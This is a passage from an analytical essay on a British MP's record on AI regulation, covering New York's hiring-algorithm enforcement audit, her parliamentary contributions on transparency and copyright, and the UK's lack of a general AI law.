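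The strongest evidence is a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, on how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

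These numbers measure how well the city checked compliance. They don't show that any particular employer discriminated, or whether hiring became fairer after 2023. But they do suggest that passing a law is not enough. New York had a law, independent auditors and fines, and the department still missed most of what the Comptroller's staff found. The misrouted calls are the most relevant to Gardner's argument. The department relied on complaints, so candidates had to know that software had assessed them, suspect that something was wrong, and reach the right office, and Gardner's disability claimant would have struggled with each of these steps.

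The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws. By November the department had more money and staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), and the law firm was advising companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

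The city has also had trouble tracking its own AI. In August, City & State (2026) reported that a separate audit by the Comptroller had criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual report had listed a record number of tools. For the hiring law, the most useful next step would be to repeat the Comptroller's comparison on newer audits to see whether the extra staff have improved the department's reviews.

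## What has Gardner argued for in Parliament?

As an MP, Gardner has asked for transparency about AI and for rules that regulators can enforce. She has said much less about the certificates, impact assessments and independent audits that featured in her earlier work. Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026) collects her contributions to technology debates between September 2024 and March 2026 from Hansard, Parliament's official record. In these contributions, she never mentions IEEE 7003 or calls for anyone to certify or independently audit an AI system.

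### A committee seat and an all-party group

Gardner sat on the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee from 21 October 2024 to 11 November 2026, according to Parliament's membership data. The committee scrutinised the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Select committees question ministers in public, gather evidence and publish recommendations, to which the government normally replies within two months. They can't change the law or make ministers accept their recommendations.

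It is unclear why her membership ended. Markson (2026) reported in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* that Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, had announced that he would split DSIT's work between three departments. This may or may not be related.

Gardner has also co-chaired the all-party parliamentary group on AI since at least January 2025, and by October 2025 she was chairing another group, on digital identity. These informal groups of MPs and peers hear from speakers and sometimes publish reports, but they have no formal powers over ministers. In a debate on digital ID that December, she told MPs "I have audited algorithms", according to Beyond The Vote's *Speeches by Gardner*. She was describing her past work on identification systems, not asking the government to require audits.

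The committee Gardner sits on can embarrass the government over delays, but it can't end them. At a session on 8 July 2026, she asked whether self-regulation could work for social media companies, which earn advertising money from anything that holds people's attention, even if it is harmful. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary at the time, replied that a joint taskforce was looking at the problem. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, interrupted to say that the committee knew that and wanted to know what the taskforce had done. The taskforce had not yet published any recommendations, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). A week later Onwurah wrote to Kendall about several unresolved matters, including the "stalled" taskforce, according to Beyond The Vote's summary of the letter, *Correspondence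 from Chair to Secretary of State for Science and Technology* (2026).

### Disclosure that someone can check

In her first speech, on 2 September 2024, Gardner told MPs that AI could save radiologists hours of work but should not replace human oversight. She cited biased risk models for child welfare and benefit fraud as examples of what can go wrong, and wanted the governance of these systems to be "transparent and accountable".

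Gardner was more specific in a January 2025 debate on the creative industries. The government was consulting on whether to let AI developers train their systems on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. She wanted developers to obtain a licence instead, with a possible exception for academic research. She also wanted them to disclose what data they had used, in a form that artists and regulators could understand. She said this would make the rules enforceable and allow creators "to seek redress", according to Parallel Parliament's *Creative Industries* (2025).

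Gardner used the same reasoning in her 2022 article about a disability claimant who can't challenge an algorithm without knowing that it exists. In Parliament she applied it to creators, since an illustrator can't ask a developer for payment without knowing that the developer copied the drawings.

She returned to this in the July 2026 session, when she recommended another MP's bill to Kendall. The bill would require bots that copy material from websites to identify themselves and explain what the material was for. Gardner called this "a very light-touch approach", and Kendall, who had not seen the bill, agreed to look at it. The approach may be too light, because a bot's operator could give a false purpose and Gardner did not suggest who would check.

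In the same session she argued that "people should have rights to their own voice and their own image." She had also raised this in May 2025, citing TikTok videos that imitate David Attenborough. Chris Bryant, the minister in that debate, personally favoured doing something. Kendall went further and called it a priority for summer and autumn 2026, but she was more hesitant about labelling AI-generated content, because some artists use AI only a little and might not want a label on everything they make.

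Gardner had also spoken about misinformation on 17 July 2025, when MPs discussed her committee's report on social media. According to Westminster Brief's archive of her contributions, she began by saying that "Our Committee's evidence supports the conclusion" that the platforms' business models encourage dangerous content. According to secondary accounts, she also asked about labelling AI content and called for "new regulatory oversight with clear, enforceable standards and penalties". She was presenting the committee's findings, so that wording may be the committee's, and it is safer to treat the call as a position she supported than as one she devised. Standards with penalties attached would be legal requirements, unlike the voluntary ones she helped to draft at the IEEE.

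In a speech on 10 March 2026 about technology sovereignty, meaning Britain's ability to rely on its own technology, Gardner asked how ministers would audit the results of a £500 million fund for British AI (Parallel Parliament, *Technology Sovereignty Debate*). She also asked who would receive the money, what value judgments would guide the choice, and whether the fund would support a diverse range of people and problems.

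This is the closest she has come in these debates to the Trustworthy AI Statement of 2021, but under that idea applicants were to answer the questions she put to the government in 2026.

Two weeks later, according to Westminster Brief, she raised with the Home Office wrongful arrests linked to live facial recognition. The first example she gave the P7003 group, in 2018, was also police use of algorithms.

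### A missed chance on automated decisions

Gardner's speech of 7 May 2025 is the hardest to reconcile with her earlier writing. MPs were debating the Data (Use and Access) Bill, and six proposed amendments concerned Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which covers automated decisions and was the law most relevant to her disability claimant.

She said the subject was "close to my heart". She saw value in the amendments and thought one included "some very welcome additions", but she preferred the bill as it stood. She thought the amendments were better suited to secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make later under an Act.

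There is a reasonable case for this, because ministers can update secondary legislation more quickly than Parliament can pass a new Act, and Gardner had complained in 2020 that law was too slow for the technology. But ministers might never write the rules. Gardner had argued that regulation neglects recourse and redress, so one might have expected her to push harder for a firm commitment.

She was more willing to challenge the government over digital ID. In October 2025 she welcomed the plan in general, but asked Kendall to reconsider making it mandatory for adults and to let people choose a non-digital alternative. Kendall replied that digital ID would be mandatory for right-to-work checks.

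### Does regulation hold back innovation?

In January 2025, Gardner told MPs, "I reject the notion that regulation inhibits innovation. It simply does not." She based this on her experience as a researcher and AI ethicist. In *Harnessing AI for a greener future*, a November 2025 article for PoliticsHome, she also argued that ethical frameworks and good governance build the public trust that lasting economic growth needs.

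Gardner made the argument more fully in her January speech. She argued that AI developers need high-quality data made by people. If developers can take it for free, fewer artists and writers will be able to make a living, and they will produce less work. Developers will then train their models on the output of other models, which could make the new models worse, a problem known as model collapse. Gardner added that she had chosen a small, high-quality dataset over a large one for her PhD, and that the resulting model had worked better than she expected.

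This is a decent argument for copyright licences, because the developers depend on the people the rule protects. It doesn't extend easily to algorithmic bias. A company that sells software for assessing disability claims depends on the benefits office that buys it, and the claimant can't take the claim to a different office. The company could treat some claimants unfairly for years without losing any business. Rules on bias may well be worth having for the claimants' sake, even though they could cost the company money.

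Gardner heard about such costs in February 2026, on the committee examining the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill raised the same choice between voluntary codes and legal duties, though it was not about AI. She asked several witnesses whether the law should require companies to make a board member responsible for cyber risk. Jill Broom saw an argument for it, but warned that it could affect some organisations disproportionately. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto wanted any burden on small firms to be proportionate to the risk. Sanjana Mehta was concerned that small firms reporting to several regulators might end up with "procedural compliance over genuine cyber-security", which is also a risk with bias profiles.

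Another witness, Chris Anley, defended voluntary codes in reply to Gardner. He said the World Health Organization's handwashing guide is entirely voluntary and saved millions of lives in the pandemic. He added that codes are valuable when they "help you to protect yourself". This is a good argument for voluntary codes in cyber-security, where a company that ignores the advice may itself be attacked by criminals, but it fails for algorithmic bias because the people harmed are not the developers who ignored the advice.

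AI certification came up once, when Ben Lyons, whose company uses AI to detect cyber-attacks, told Gardner that the company was accredited for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. She had asked about the risks of combining AI with cyber-security, and did not follow up on the standard.

Her questions were more cautious than her claim that regulation "simply does not" inhibit innovation. She worried about the regulatory burden on small and very small businesses. When an opposition MP proposed giving the government twelve months to assess the new reporting rules and publish plans for a single reporting channel, she thought the deadline was very tight. She had worked for an NHS service that tried to bring the regulators of medical AI together, and three years on it was "still ironing out all the glitches". Her questions support a weaker claim, that regulation need not hold back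 innovation if regulators coordinate and keep the demands on small firms reasonable.

### Britain still has no general AI law

At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Labour came to power with a manifesto commitment on the safe development of the most advanced AI models. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness said the promised bill was delayed and expected it to be too narrow to deal with systems already in use. In June 2026, members of the House of Lords were still pressing for a bill covering all sectors (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

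The Joint Committee on Human Rights made the most detailed call on 14 September 2026, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. This committee of MPs and peers is separate from the one Gardner sat on. *Lord Alton elected Chair of Joint Committee on Human Rights* does not list her as a member in late 2024, and Parliament's data from December 2025 do not include it among her committees, so the report's conclusions should not be credited to her.

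The committee's recommendations are nonetheless close to what Gardner and Women Leading in AI had asked for. The committee wanted a single AI regulator with the power to punish wrongdoing, and prior approval for some high-risk systems. Organisations would have to tell people when an AI system that could significantly affect them was in use. The committee also wanted stronger data protection rules, because a "human in the loop" is not necessarily meaningfully involved. Gardner had made the same point in 2022 with her example of the junior administrator who defers to an algorithm. Low-risk systems would face fewer requirements, to limit the cost to business, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

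The government, by contrast, wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law, and plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to get it, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham argues that Britain is well placed to broker a deal because it is a close ally of the United States and also works with the EU, China and India. A British law alone would have limited influence over the American and Chinese companies that lead AI development.

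Ministers have also had reason to doubt that Parliament can keep up. Kendall told Gardner's committee that the Online Safety Act had taken eight years and was still not fully in force. She feared that companies would find a way around very specific rules.

International agreement may not come quickly either. Hours before Burnham called for global AI standards at the United Nations in September, Donald Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, reported that month that Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration on keeping AI under human control. In October, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, wrote that the government was struggling to agree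 how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

AI assurance, meaning checks on whether AI systems are safe and work as claimed, is also largely voluntary for the most advanced models. Their developers cooperate with the government's AI Security Institute by choice, and the institute has no statutory powers. On 30 November 2026 Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement: human control, transparency, independent verification, and using AI for good. Under the third, independent experts would check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

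Independent verification is close to the independent audits that Gardner and her co-authors expected in 2021 to become a standard requirement. But Burnham was responding to the institute's warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, and his proposal targets the companies building the most powerful models. A benefits office might use a much simpler system to score disability claims. An agreement with those companies would not require the office to tell claimants about the system or give them a way to appeal.
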